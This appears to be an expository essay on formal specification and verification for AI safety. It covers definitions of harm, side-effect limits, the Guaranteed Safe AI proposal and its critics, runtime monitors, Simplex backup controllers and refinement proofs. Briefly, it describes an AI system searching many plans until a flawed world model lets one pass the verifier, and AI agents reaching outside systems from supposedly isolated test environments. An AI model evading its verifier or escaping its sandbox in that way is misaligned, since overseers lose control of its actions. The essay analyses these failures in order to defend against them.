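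At least half of patients do better with strong antibiotics than with none, and at least half do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones. But at least two thirds do worse with weak antibiotics than with none. A doctor who switches whenever the new treatment helps at least as many patients as it harms can therefore go from no antibiotics to strong ones, then to weak ones, and then back to none. The comparisons form a circle because they count patients and ignore how much better or worse off each one is. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to call a treatment harmful only if it lowers average utility, which can't produce a circle. The score U − λh also can't produce one if the default stays fixed, because every treatment then gets a single number.

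However, the two treatments in the first example are equally good by the average-utility definition, because a patient has an 80 per cent chance of recovery with either. One can reasonably argue that nothing else should matter to the patient. Richens and colleagues think it also matters whether the doctor or the disease caused a death. This disagreement is about ethics, so no calculation can settle it.

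### What the action caused

Treatment 2 kills 200 patients, but the formula counts only 100 of them as harmed, because the other 100 would have died of the disease. It seems odd that a drug could kill someone without harming them. Beckers and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits his body. He would have died anyway, but the heart attack still seems to have harmed him.

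Their definition is about causes. Let u(o) be the utility of the actual outcome o, and d a default utility. An action harms a person if

- u(o) < d, and
- the action, rather than some alternative, caused o rather than an outcome o′ with u(o′) > u(o).

One test for whether an action caused an outcome is to hold some facts at their actual values, change the action and check whether the outcome changes. For a patient killed by treatment 2, one such fact is that the disease did not kill them. If this stays fixed and the doctor withholds the drug, the patient lives, so the drug caused the death. By this test, treatment 2 harms all 200 patients. The result depends on the model distinguishing death by drug from death by disease, and on no treatment being the only alternative. Richens and colleagues have a more elaborate formula that follows chosen causal paths and can handle such cases. Beckers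 and colleagues object that modellers can choose the paths to get the result they want.

The default utility d separates harm from a failure to help. Suppose Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, yet few people would say Batman harmed him. If d is the utility of having no new clubs, the first condition fails and there is no harm. But if Batman were a professional golfer who had bought clubs for Robin, his caddy, every season, d would be higher and keeping them would count as harm. Similarly, failing to tip a waiter can be harmful in the United States but not in countries where nobody expects a tip.

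Bob's accident shows that the list of alternatives matters too. Beckers and colleagues assign utility 1 to no injury, 0.5 to hitting the fence and 0 to hitting the stationary car, and set d to 1. By their definition, steering into the fence harms Bob, but it is not strict harm, which also requires that the alternative would have turned out at least as well. Bob would have been worse off if the car had done nothing, so the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified. Bob replies that the car should have alerted him, because he would have swerved around the obstacle. If "alert Bob" is added to the model and he is right about his driving, steering into the fence becomes strict harm. The definition does not settle whether the model should include that alternative or whether Bob would have avoided the obstacle.

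Each group has also found cases that the other's definition handles badly. Under Richens and colleagues' definition, the default action can never harm anyone. Suppose the default is to follow clinical guidelines, and a doctor who follows them gives a patient a drug that triggers a rare and terrible allergic reaction. By this definition the doctor has done no harm, which Beckers and colleagues consider clearly wrong. Richens and colleagues reply that the rival definition counts some harmless actions as harmful and is too hard to compute except in small models. Beckers and colleagues concede that the general problem is intractable, but expect the models people need in practice to be small.

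*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses another baseline. It compares two actions and measures the share of people who do worse under the one that is better on average. The measure applies at each step of a sequence of decisions.

### "Does what I asked" and "breaks nothing else"

A limit on side effects is meant to cover damage that nobody thought of in advance. Let v be the value of some variable after the system acts, v⁰ the value it would have had if the system had done nothing, and M the set of variables that the task allows the system to change. A strict limit requires

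v = v⁰ for every variable outside M

A softer limit gives each variable a weight w and adds up the changes outside M:

Σ w × |v − v⁰| ≤ ε

If a robot may change only its own position and that of a cup, knocking over a lamp violates that limit, even though nobody wrote a rule about lamps.

The difficulty lies in "every variable". To check that the robot followed the request "put the cup on the kitchen table", one only has to look at the cup and the table. To check that it broke nothing else, one needs a description of everything it might affect. Inside a program this is often feasible, because the program's memory is finite and a language such as Dafny can make each procedure declare which parts it may modify. No such list exists for the outside world. An AI agent that sends an email uses some of the recipient's time and may influence a decision at another company. A proof can't cover that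 decision if the model of the world omits it, but if the model includes everything, the strict limit forbids the email because sending it uses a little electricity. The softer limit would allow the email, but someone has to choose the weights, which means deciding which effects matter.

Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline. If M doesn't include the patient's survival, every patient whom a treatment saves counts as a side effect. The last row of this table shows the result for the two treatments:

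| Definition | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 | Tells them apart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local robustness | Does not apply | Does not apply | No |
| Forbidden state: a patient dies | Violated | Violated | No |
| Probability of death | 0.2 | 0.2 | No |
| Change in log-odds of death, compared with no treatment | −1.39 | −1.39 | No |
| Average utility | 0.8 | 0.8 | No |
| Expected counterfactual harm | 0 | 0.1 | Yes |
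| Patients harmed per 1,000, by the causal definition | 0 | 200 | Yes |
| Patients per 1,000 whose survival changes | 300 | 500 | Yes, but this includes lives saved |

One could also put "killed by the drug" into the forbidden set B, which would tell the treatments apart, but someone would still have to determine which deaths the drug caused. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists writing specifications that capture the desired intent without undesired side effects as a problem that still needs research.

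### Can safety be specified at all?

Both groups that defined harm think it can be formalised, provided that people supply the utilities and the default. Others believe that safety can be stated but not computed. *The Alignment Trap* (2025), a preprint, claims to prove that verifying a system's safety is coNP-complete, even with some tolerance for error, which means that no known method is fast in every case. The preprint concludes that no system can be both an AI and safety-critical in the traditional engineering sense, but this doesn't follow from that result. Chip designers routinely solve problems of the same theoretical difficulty, because the cases they meet in practice are often much easier than the worst case.

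The preprint also claims that safe policies make up a vanishingly small part of all possible policies. Even if this is true, it is weak evidence that engineers can't find one. Only one of the infinitely many functions on lists of numbers sorts every list into ascending order, but programmers can easily write it because they don't pick functions at random.

A third position is that no formula can state what people mean by safety. *The Specification Trap* (2025) reports a proof by Yao that no finite list of prohibited behaviours can equal what people intend, for tasks that no finite description can fully capture. The result depends on that condition, and it isn't obvious which real tasks meet it. The paper does not claim that values are impossible to represent formally. It describes specifications as useful safety measures for tools, but not as a solution for autonomous systems. The philosopher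 Ben Bradley, whom Beckers and colleagues quote, objects instead to the concept of harm, which he calls a "Frankensteinian jumble" and would replace with better-behaved notions.

A proof about equality leaves another option open. Let A be the set of behaviours that people would accept, and Φ the set that the specification allows. Yao's result is about whether Φ can equal A, but safety needs only

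Φ ⊆ A

A specification may forbid many harmless behaviours as long as it forbids all the harmful ones. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly points out that an incomplete specification isn't necessarily unsafe. Whether an omission is dangerous depends on the task, the environment and the actions the system can take. If a program has no network access, its specification can safely leave out email.

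Ammann uses the same idea to answer critics who say that no formal specification can capture what people mean by safety. A specification only has to mark which states are acceptable in one setting, not express everything people value, and it can err on the side of caution. To guarantee that a virus can't infect people, for example, Ammann would check each of its proteins against every protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it enter a cell. This rule would also reject some helpful gene therapies. It would accept a virus that attacks only crops, so people still have to choose which dangers the specification should cover.

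### An electricity grid and a chatbot

Ammann thinks that this approach suits electricity grids but not chatbots. A simple grid specification supports the first half of this claim. Let f(t) be the frequency of the alternating current, p(t) the power flowing through a line, and c that line's capacity. Two basic requirements are

49.8 ≤ f(t) ≤ 50.2

|p(t)| ≤ c for every line

The frequency limits are illustrative values in hertz for a grid that normally runs at 50. Operators measure these quantities constantly, and engineers understand from physics why the limits matter. A controller has a fairly small set of actions, such as changing a power station's output or opening a switch. The total demand of millions of customers is much more predictable than the demand of any one of them. Ammann considers this an important condition, because the approach is poorly suited to problems where the result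 depends on what particular people do. Conservative limits waste some capacity but leave the grid useful.

The two requirements are still too weak. A controller could keep the frequency and every line within limits by disconnecting half the customers. A third requirement, that everyone receives the power they need, rules out this controller, but no controller can meet it when several power stations fail at once. The specification therefore needs an order of disconnection, for example factories before homes and hospitals last. Engineers can write this order down exactly, and a regulator or a citizen can read it and object. Ammann's reply is convincing for the grid, because the remaining decisions fit into a short list of requirements that people can understand and argue about.

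It is hard even to define a forbidden state for a chatbot. A nurse may need to know the lethal dose of a common painkiller, but the same information is dangerous for someone in despair. The harm depends on who reads the answer and what they do next, neither of which is in the text. One could satisfy Φ ⊆ A by allowing only a few thousand reviewed answers, but the result would hardly be a chatbot. Ammann concedes that natural language is too open a domain for a formal specification of safety. Dickson, one of the critics to whom Ammann replies, also doubts that anyone will build a chatbot with a proof that it never misinforms.

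Some narrow properties of a chatbot are easy to formalise, such as never printing a stored password or never making a payment without a logged approval. These properties limit what the chatbot can do with its tools but restrict almost nothing it might say. For the rest, one could define harm in ordinary language and estimate its probability, as Bengio and colleagues suggested in 2024. The guarantee would then depend on good data about harm, and they left how to produce that data to future work.

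### Who decides what counts as harm

Laws use the word "harm" freely. Beckers and colleagues found more than 25 uses of "harm" or "harmful" in the European Commission's 2021 proposal for its AI Act, and the Commission itself reported that stakeholders wanted a definition. A formal definition has to name the people whose interests count. *Owner-Harm* (2026) considers only the owner, who deploys an AI agent and is accountable for it. If the owner's utility is U, the state before the agent acts is s₀ and the state afterwards is s′, the agent causes owner-harm when

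U(s′) < U(s₀)

and one of its actions caused the change. This is a sensible way to protect a company from its own software. But an agent that overcharges customers and raises the owner's profit causes no owner-harm.

Definitions also differ on whether failing to help counts as harm. *AgentDoG* (2026) counts inaction and missed opportunities as harm if they happen because an agent fails to do its job properly. For Beckers and colleagues, the answer depends on the default utility, and people with different interests will choose different defaults. They describe an AI system that reads brain scans more accurately than doctors do overall, but overlooks one patient's operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family compares this outcome with what a human doctor would probably have found. The hospital argues that using the system was the best policy, and that the only fair comparison is with outcomes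 that were possible under that policy.

Ammann thinks society should ideally set its risk criteria through collective deliberation. An explicit specification would help because outsiders can inspect it, whereas companies may keep their AI systems' instructions secret. But some choices are technical enough that few people would recognise them as ethical questions. For example, Richens and colleagues applied their rule to a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, based on clinical trial data. Raising λ from 0 to 100 lowered the best dose from 19.3 to 17.3 milligrams a day, and no theorem determines which value is right.

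## Does a proof about a model of the world hold in the world?

Even when people have agreed on a specification and a verifier has proved that a system meets it, the proved claim is S ∥ E ⊨ Φ, which depends on the world model E. E can be almost empty for a sorting routine, but for a self-driving car it has to cover brakes, weather and other drivers, which nobody can describe exactly.

### A check between the AI system and the world

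*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known proposal for giving AI systems such guarantees. Under this proposal, an AI system's output takes effect only after passing a check with three components. The world model predicts the output's effects. The safety specification defines, in the terms of that model, which effects are acceptable. The verifier uses both to determine whether, or how reliably, the output meets the specification.

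For example, an AI system might propose a plan for heating a chemical tank. The world model predicts the temperatures the plan could produce, and the specification requires the tank to stay below 60 degrees. If the verifier finds a proof that the plan complies, the plan runs, even if nobody understands how the AI system came up with it.

The formal definition also allows for degrees of compliance. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and m is a world model. The specification assigns each pair a number φ(π, m) between 0 and 1, such as the probability of harm, and the verifier calculates or estimates this number. The system may use the policy only if the result lies in a permitted range, for example

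φ(π, m) ≤ 0.000001

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the training data contain hidden assumptions | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A learned black-box simulator | Human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI system | A standard set of tests |
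| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written formal rules for a few manageable properties | Randomised tests built from a template |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws | Formal logic, with neural networks to recognise some concepts | Fuzzing based on inputs and outputs |
| 5 | None needed, because the specification covers all possible worlds | Formal parts that AI writes and people audit | Fuzzing that also uses internal states |
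| 6 | | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety | A search that would cover every case if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | The same search, aimed first at likely failures |
| 8 | | | The same search, with a known limit on what it has missed so far |
| 9 | | | A proof, or a sound upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | A proof or bound short enough for people to read and check |

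They think strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. One system can mix levels, for example by modelling its sensors rigorously and its users loosely. But a strong verifier can't make up for a weak world model. A level 9 verifier with a level 1 model gives a rigorous result about a black-box simulator. That simulator can predict ordinary conditions very well and still be wrong about the rare ones in which accidents happen. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Yu (2026) concludes that safety cannot be inferred from predictive accuracy alone.

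### Right without being exact

The world model doesn't have to predict exactly what will happen. Suppose ten minutes of heating brings the tank to 43.7 degrees on one day and 46.1 on another. A model that predicts only "below 50 degrees" is right both times, and because the safety limit is 60 degrees, that prediction is enough to prove the plan safe.

Such a model is a sound over-approximation, like the device model that allowed replies in any order. Let R(s, a) be the set of states that action a can really produce from state s, and M(s, a) the set that the model allows. The model is sound if

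R(s, a) ⊆ M(s, a) for every s and a

A proof about every state in M(s, a) therefore covers the real ones, and the verifier can repeat the argument for each step of a plan. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour the same way. The model lists everything a person might do, instead of predicting what they will do, and the verifier has to show that the system is safe in every case.

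The verifier rejects some safe and useful actions because a sound model's predictions can be too loose. Suppose a longer heating plan would never take the tank above 55 degrees, but the model can only predict that the tank stays below 65. The verifier can't prove that the tank stays below 60, so the plan doesn't run. A model that predicted "below 1,000 degrees" for every plan would be sound, but no heating plan would pass. Soundness alone is therefore easy to achieve, but it is hard to build a sound model that is precise enough to let useful plans through.

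Uncertainty also grows with time. If each minute of prediction widens the possible range by 1 degree, the range is 5 degrees wide after five minutes and 60 degrees wide after an hour. A new measurement narrows it again. This is one reason Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving an AI system's output for a limited period, after which the system must pass a new check or move to a safe mode.

Some loss of useful actions is unavoidable even with a perfect model. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) considers a program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. The program is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem, is true. A checker that never approves an unsafe program cannot approve every safe one, because it could then solve every puzzle of this kind,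 which no program can do. But in simulations with 2.2 million random programs, such cases were rare unless built deliberately. In practice, engineers will probably lose more useful actions to loose models than to this theorem.

### When the model is wrong

Let V be the event that the system violates its specification in the real world, and M the event that the world model is sound. The laws of probability give

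P(V) = P(V | M) × P(M) + P(V | not M) × P(not M)

Suppose the proof shows that a violation has a probability of at most ε if the model is sound, and the model is unsound with probability δ. The proof provides no information about P(V | not M), which could be as high as 1. P(M) can't be more than 1 either, so

P(V) ≤ ε + δ

If ε is one in a million and the model error δ is 1 per cent, the bound is 1.0001 per cent. Making the proof a thousand times stronger lowers the bound only to 1.0000001 per cent, while halving δ nearly halves the bound.

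The bound is pessimistic because it assumes that every model error leads to a violation. If only one in 1,000 does, the probability of a violation is about 11 in a million, and model error still accounts for 10 of those 11.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, used the same equation to examine expert estimates of catastrophic risks. In their example, a report gives the probability of a catastrophe as one in a billion. If the chance that the report's argument is flawed is one in 1,000, and the chance of catastrophe in that case is also one in 1,000, the overall probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's estimate. They divide the possible flaws into inadequate theories, inadequate models and mistakes in calculation. A machine-checked proof makes mistakes in calculation very unlikely, but it doesn't make the theory or the model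 any more adequate.

A good value for δ is hard to find. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of scientific papers if all of them received the scrutiny that top journals' papers get. They consider this a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, so 1 per cent is not an especially pessimistic guess for δ in a new world model. A second argument that doesn't share the first one's assumptions can reduce the risk.

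A small error rate can also add up. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model that is wrong with a probability of at most δ at each step. If a policy provably meets its specification in the model for n steps, it does so in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − δ)ⁿ

A controller that acts once a second takes 86,400 steps a day. At that rate, a δ of one in a million per step guarantees only about a 92 per cent chance of a day without a violation.

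These calculations treat δ as fixed, but an AI system could raise it. A system that tries millions of plans until the verifier accepts one may find a plan that passes only because of a mistake in the model. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs did not cover. The belief that a test environment is sealed off is also part of a world model. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed security tests in which AI agents reached real outside systems from environments that were supposed to be isolated.

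Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, suggests a partial defence in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. If the AI system must also prove that its solution is the only correct one, it can only give that solution or decline to answer, so it can't pick an answer with a hidden harmful effect from many acceptable ones. Few practical problems have exactly one solution, though, and a proof of uniqueness still relies on the model. Ammann also limits the proposal to AI systems that can't discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone.

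### Simplified models, starting conditions and Mars

Andrew Dickson, one of the proposal's main critics, argues that any guarantee will cover only "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. Ammann agrees that the guarantees are about models, but replies that a simplified model can still be sound. Ammann's example is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The soft rubber of the bat was the hardest part to model, and the researchers represented it with three extra springs. The simulation was still good enough for the robot to beat most human players.

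The example shows that a crude model can be useful, but not that it can be sound. A guarantee would need a proven limit on the model's error, and Ammann acknowledges that nobody had proved one for the springs. The robot could do without one because losing an occasional point does no harm. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites research on learning world models with measurable error and proposes building agents around them, but presents this as a vision for future work.

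Dickson also objects that a proof about the physical world would need detailed and complete data about its starting conditions. Ammann replies that only an exact prediction needs exact data. A bouncing-ball example in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) helps test this reply. Platzer uses a logic for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion, and tries to prove that a ball starting at height H never rises above H. The claim is false as stated, because someone might throw the ball upwards. It becomes provable if the ball starts at rest, gravity pulls it down, and, for simplicity, it bounces without losing speed. The proof then covers every starting height and every strength of gravity, so nobody has to measure either.

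The ball's starting speed does matter, but a rough limit is enough. If the speed is at most v and gravity has strength g, the ball can't rise above

H + v² / (2g)

On Earth, an uncertainty of 1 metre per second in the starting speed adds about 5 centimetres to the bound. Ammann's reply therefore works for systems in which small differences at the start have small effects later. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small differences grow quickly, and after a while the only sound prediction is too vague to be useful. Ammann accepts this limit and recommends the approach for areas that scientists understand well and that chaotic dynamics don't dominate.

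Dickson's best-known example is the landing of the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers had verified that the onboard software would run correctly, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed, or that a short circuit wouldn't stop the computer. He is right about what that proof covered, but proofs about physical motion are also possible. Platzer lists several, including proofs about ground robots and railway systems. Each depends on equations for the motion, so it holds in the world only if those equations are an adequate model. Ammann concedes that the systems verified so far are simpler than the ones the proposal is aimed at, and that verifying them took a great deal of labour. The hope is that AI assistants will help experts write much larger models, which people would then audit.

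Dickson also asks how, in practice, anyone can know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. A manufacturer could have made a mistake or added a back door. Ammann proposes cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a particular system, together with hardware that resists tampering. These measures can show that nobody has swapped the software or the proof since someone approved them, but not that the chip matched its design when it left the factory. The reply therefore works only if people already have reason to trust the hardware.

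### Has the problem only moved?

Hatfield-Dodds argues that even a small AI model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools. Ammann largely agrees but considers the objection irrelevant, because the proposal requires proofs about the AI system's outputs, not its parameters. This reply succeeds because an output such as a heating plan is short, regardless of the size of the model that produced it.

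His other main argument is harder to answer. He says that introducing a world model hasn't solved the problem but "just moved it around a bit", since someone must now show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong and why. Dalrymple and colleagues, who had anticipated a similar criticism, point out that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so regulators and outside experts can challenge them. This is an advantage over assumptions hidden in training data, but δ falls only if someone finds and corrects the mistakes in the stated assumptions.

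Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI systems can become dangerous by carrying out complicated plans reliably, then people must be able to build world models that are accurate enough to stop them. This is less convincing, because an attacker only needs to predict the results of one plan and can correct it along the way, while a guarantee has to cover every plan that the verifier might approve. The AI system's knowledge of the world may also be in a form that nobody can read or check.

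The dispute is clearest over machines that synthesise DNA. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed that such machines should come with safety proofs. Hatfield-Dodds took this to mean proving that each sequence is safe for humans, which he thinks would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He says scientists don't know the function of about 40 per cent of human RNA. Ammann's rule of rejecting any virus that might enter a human cell avoids simulating a whole body. But the rule is sound only if scientists can reliably predict the protein interactions involved and have not overlooked another way for a sequence to do harm. Ammann admits that the full plan is too hard for current capabilities.

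Omohundro gives a simpler answer in a comment on Ammann's post. A biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the proof would only have to show that the machine can't make anything else. This requires a model of the machine but not of the human body, which makes it far more feasible. The machine would refuse every new sequence, including harmless ones, until the board approved it. The board would have to make the difficult biological judgements.

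People are the hardest part of the world to model. Designers of a warehouse robot can assume that a person may walk in any direction at up to 2 metres per second. If the robot takes 1.5 seconds to stop, it has to start braking while the person is still at least 3 metres away, plus the distance the robot travels while braking. This makes the robot somewhat slower, but it remains useful. No such limit is available for what a chatbot's readers may do with an answer. Another commenter on Ammann's post asked how anyone could construct a sound over-approximation of human psychology, and neither the post nor the original proposal contains a method.

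Ammann's replies are therefore strongest for machines and industrial processes whose physics engineers already understand and can measure. Dalrymple and colleagues give bridges as a precedent. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the rate below 0.4 per cent. The replies are weak for biology that scientists do not yet understand, and they fail where the outcome depends on how particular people react to what an AI system tells them.

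Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop where the proposal took shape but declined to be a co-author. In a comment on the post, he calls it laughable to claim that useful sound over-approximations are feasible, and complains that advocates stress well-understood domains when they discuss feasibility but advanced AI in general when they discuss importance. The proofs about robots and trains count against his first point, at least for simple machines. His second is fair, because success with an industrial controller is little evidence about an AI system that talks to millions of people. He also asked for a demonstration, and another commenter replied that ARIA, a British research agency, was funding projects that should serve as tests.

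### Noticing that the model is wrong

A runtime monitor compares the model's predictions with what happens while the system is running. Suppose the tank is at 40 degrees at noon with the heater on, and the model allows anything from 40 to 42 degrees a minute later. If the sensor reads 41.3, the plan continues. If it reads 45, the temperature is outside the range the model allows, so the proof no longer applies and the monitor triggers a fail-safe action, such as switching off the heater.

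The monitor could contain mistakes, so Platzer describes a method called ModelPlex that derives the monitor from the verified model and proves that the comparison is correct. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) applies the method to robots. The monitor checks whether the model could have produced the new sensor values from the previous ones, and stops the robot if it couldn't.

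How much this helps depends on when the monitor detects the problem. As *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) explains, a monitor that checks a command before it reaches the motors can discard it. A monitor that checks the physical result can detect a departure from the model only after it has begun. The fail-safe action then has to work in conditions that the model failed to predict, so a proof that it works in the model is no longer enough.

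Monitoring also works only if the sensors are accurate, take readings often enough and measure the right things. If pressure builds up in the tank while the temperature stays normal, a monitor with only a thermometer will not react.

Hatfield-Dodds says in his comment that monitoring is an excellent idea but would be pointless if people believed they had a guarantee. That would be true of an unconditional guarantee, but a proof that holds only if the model is sound gives engineers a good reason to watch for signs that the model isn't. He has a point about the word "guaranteed", though, since it is easy to read as unconditional.

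### Handing over while recovery is possible

Stopping a program is not always safe. Dalrymple and colleagues note that nobody should switch off a self-driving car's controller on the road, and that such systems need a trustworthy backup. The standard design, called Simplex, pairs an advanced controller with a more cautious one, as Ammann describes. It dates from the 1990s. Nobody has to verify the advanced controller, because a decision module hands control to the backup when necessary. In the traditional version, described in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), engineers certify both the backup and the decision module in advance.

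Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, showed that the backup doesn't need to be verified if the decision module checks its plans while the system runs. The system repeats these steps:

1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The backup controller builds a plan that starts with this command and ends in a condition that is safe to maintain forever, such as standing still.
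3. The decision module checks whether the whole plan is safe in the model, whatever disturbances the model allows.
4. If the plan passes, it replaces the stored one. If it fails, or the check takes too long, the decision module keeps the stored plan.
5. The system carries out the first command of the stored plan and keeps the rest for the next round.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a parked truck 70 metres away, and in the model its brakes slow it by 5 metres per second every second. It then needs 40 metres to stop. The advanced controller proposes driving on for another second. This would leave 50 metres, so the plan "drive on for one second, then brake" passes. A second later the controller proposes the same again, but this would leave only 30 metres. The new plan fails, so the car carries out the rest of the stored plan by braking, and stops 10 metres from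 the truck.

The proof's invariant is that the stored plan is always safe from the current state. The proof assumes this is true at the start, and the decision module keeps it true by replacing a safe plan only with another safe plan. The result holds even if both controllers produce nonsense. In simulations by Mehmood and colleagues, neural networks steering a group of F-16 aircraft across a circle caused a collision when they flew without the decision module. With it, 15 aircraft crossed while staying at least 1,500 feet apart.

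Mehmood and colleagues point out that a decision module that rejected every new plan would also be safe. They therefore prove a second theorem, giving conditions under which the advanced controller always stays in control. Each of its commands must leave a safe plan available, the backup controller must find a safe plan whenever one exists, and the decision module must accept every safe plan.

Both theorems assume that the model is accurate. If the road is icy and the brakes slow the car by only 3 metres per second every second, the car needs about 67 metres to stop. It starts braking 50 metres from the truck, so it hits the truck at 10 metres per second. A runtime monitor would notice the weak braking almost at once, but by then no plan could prevent the crash. A more cautious model that allowed for ice would have made the car brake at 70 metres and stop just in time. On a dry road, the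 same model would make the car brake much earlier than necessary.

The design also needs a state the system can safely stay in. A car can pull over and a drone can land. For groups of fast aircraft, which can't stop, Mehmood and colleagues suggest flying in non-overlapping circles until a person intervenes. An electricity grid can't simply shut down, so its backup controller has to keep the power on. Once people have read a message or text that an AI system released, the system can't undo that, so a backup controller can protect against any resulting harm only if the check takes place before release.

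## When do proofs about parts add up to a proof about the whole?

When engineers verify a large system, they usually prove something about each part and then need a further argument that the results combine. Refinement connects descriptions of one system at different levels of detail, from an abstract specification down to the code. Assume-guarantee contracts connect components that run side by side, such as a sensor and a controller.

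A heater in a drying room is enough to show both. The room must stay below 50 degrees, and the controller switches the heater off when the sensor reads 45. The sensor errs by at most 1 degree, so the room is at 46 degrees or less when the heater goes off. The hot metal then warms the room by at most 3 more degrees. The highest possible temperature is therefore

45 + 1 + 3 = 49

### From a description down to code

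Let B(A) be the set of behaviours that an abstract description A allows, and B(C) the set that a more detailed description C allows. C refines A if

B(C) ⊆ B(A)

If every behaviour in B(A) has some property, every behaviour in B(C) has it too. Engineers can therefore prove the property for C by proving it for A, which is simpler.

For the heater, A could be the rule that the heater must be off at 46 degrees or above and may be on or off below that. C is the real controller, which switches the heater off whenever the sensor reads 45 or more. When the room is at 46 or above, the sensor reads at least 45, so C keeps the heater off as A requires. The proof that the room stays below 50 uses only A and the 3 degrees of leftover heat. A controller that switches the heater off at 43 also refines A, so engineers could install it without repeating the proof about the room.

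The refinement proof fails if the sensor can be off by up to 3 degrees. The room could be at nearly 48 degrees while the sensor reads just under 45, so C would leave the heater on when A requires it to be off. The room could then reach 45 + 3 + 3 = 51 degrees.

For a program with many states, people usually prove refinement one step at a time, using a relation R that links each state s of C to the states σ of A that s can represent. R must link each starting state of C to a starting state of A. Then, whenever R(s, σ) holds and C can move from s to s′, A must be able to move from σ to some σ′ for which R(s′, σ′) holds. By induction, A can match every step C takes. As Hawblitzel, Howell and colleagues explain in *IronFleet*, A may need no step or several to match one step of C. For example, A needs no step when C copies data from one internal buffer to another, because the copy doesn't change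 the abstract state.

Refinement is also transitive. If the code refines a design and the design refines a specification, then the code refines the specification. So even when the code is very different from the specification, the proof can be split into several manageable steps.

A heater that never turns on also refines A, just as a car that never leaves its garage avoids every forbidden state.

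### Contracts between components

An assume-guarantee contract has two parts. Write ⟨P⟩ M ⟨G⟩ if component M guarantees G as long as its surroundings satisfy P. The simplest rule for combining two components is:

if ⟨true⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩ and ⟨P⟩ M₂ ⟨G⟩, then ⟨true⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨G⟩

Here M₁ is the sensor, and M₂ is the controller with its heater. P means that the sensor's readings are within 1 degree, and G means that the room stays below 50 degrees. M₁ guarantees P without any assumption, and M₂ guarantees G if P holds, so together they guarantee G. A different sensor with an error of at most half a degree also satisfies P, so switching to it doesn't require verifying the controller again.

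Real sensors work only within some range. Suppose this one is accurate to 1 degree only while the room is below 50. The sensor's contract now relies on the controller's guarantee, and the controller's contract relies on the sensor's:

- If the readings are accurate, the room is below 50.
- If the room is below 50, the readings are accurate.

Both contracts hold for a room at 60 degrees with a very inaccurate reading, because the "if" part of each is false, so together they prove nothing about the room.

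The argument works once it takes time into account. The temperature now depends on what the controller did earlier, so the contracts can refer to steps:

- If the readings were accurate at every step before n, the room is below 50 at step n.
- If the room was below 50 at every step up to and including n, the reading at step n is accurate.

The room starts below 50, so the reading at step 0 is accurate. The room is therefore below 50 at step 1, the reading at step 1 is accurate, and so on for every later step. The circular reasoning is sound because each component relies only on what the other has already done.

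This method works for safety properties, where any violation has a first moment, but it fails for many liveness properties. Suppose two programs each guarantee to send a message eventually if the other does. Both can wait forever without breaking their contracts, so neither has a first step at which it went wrong. Proving that a message is eventually sent requires something more, such as a rule about which program sends first.

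A second heater of the same type creates a different problem. Each manufacturer has proved that its heater, alone in the room, keeps the temperature below 50. With both running, the room may be at 46 degrees when the heaters switch off, and each then adds up to 3 degrees:

45 + 1 + 3 + 3 = 52

Both heaters work as specified, and both proofs are correct, but each proof assumes that nothing else warms the room after its own heater has switched off. An engineer who tried to combine the contracts would find that neither heater guarantees what the other assumes, but only if someone had written the assumption down. The engineer could then lower the switch-off reading to 42 on both heaters, which gives 42 + 1 + 6 = 49.

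### Twenty person-years for one kernel

The main success of refinement is the microkernel seL4. The 2010 article *seL4* describes three layers and illustrates them with the scheduler, the part of the kernel that decides which thread (a running program or part of one) gets the processor next. The abstract specification allows the scheduler to pick any thread that is ready to run, or an idle thread. The executable specification makes threads at the same priority level take turns, and adds the queues needed for this. The C code implements the queues with pointers and arrays.

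The developers proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable one. Refinement is transitive, so the C code also refines the abstract specification. The proof assumes that programs running on the kernel can make any change to any memory they can access. This is a sound over-approximation of their behavior, so the theorem covers all such programs, even faulty or malicious ones.

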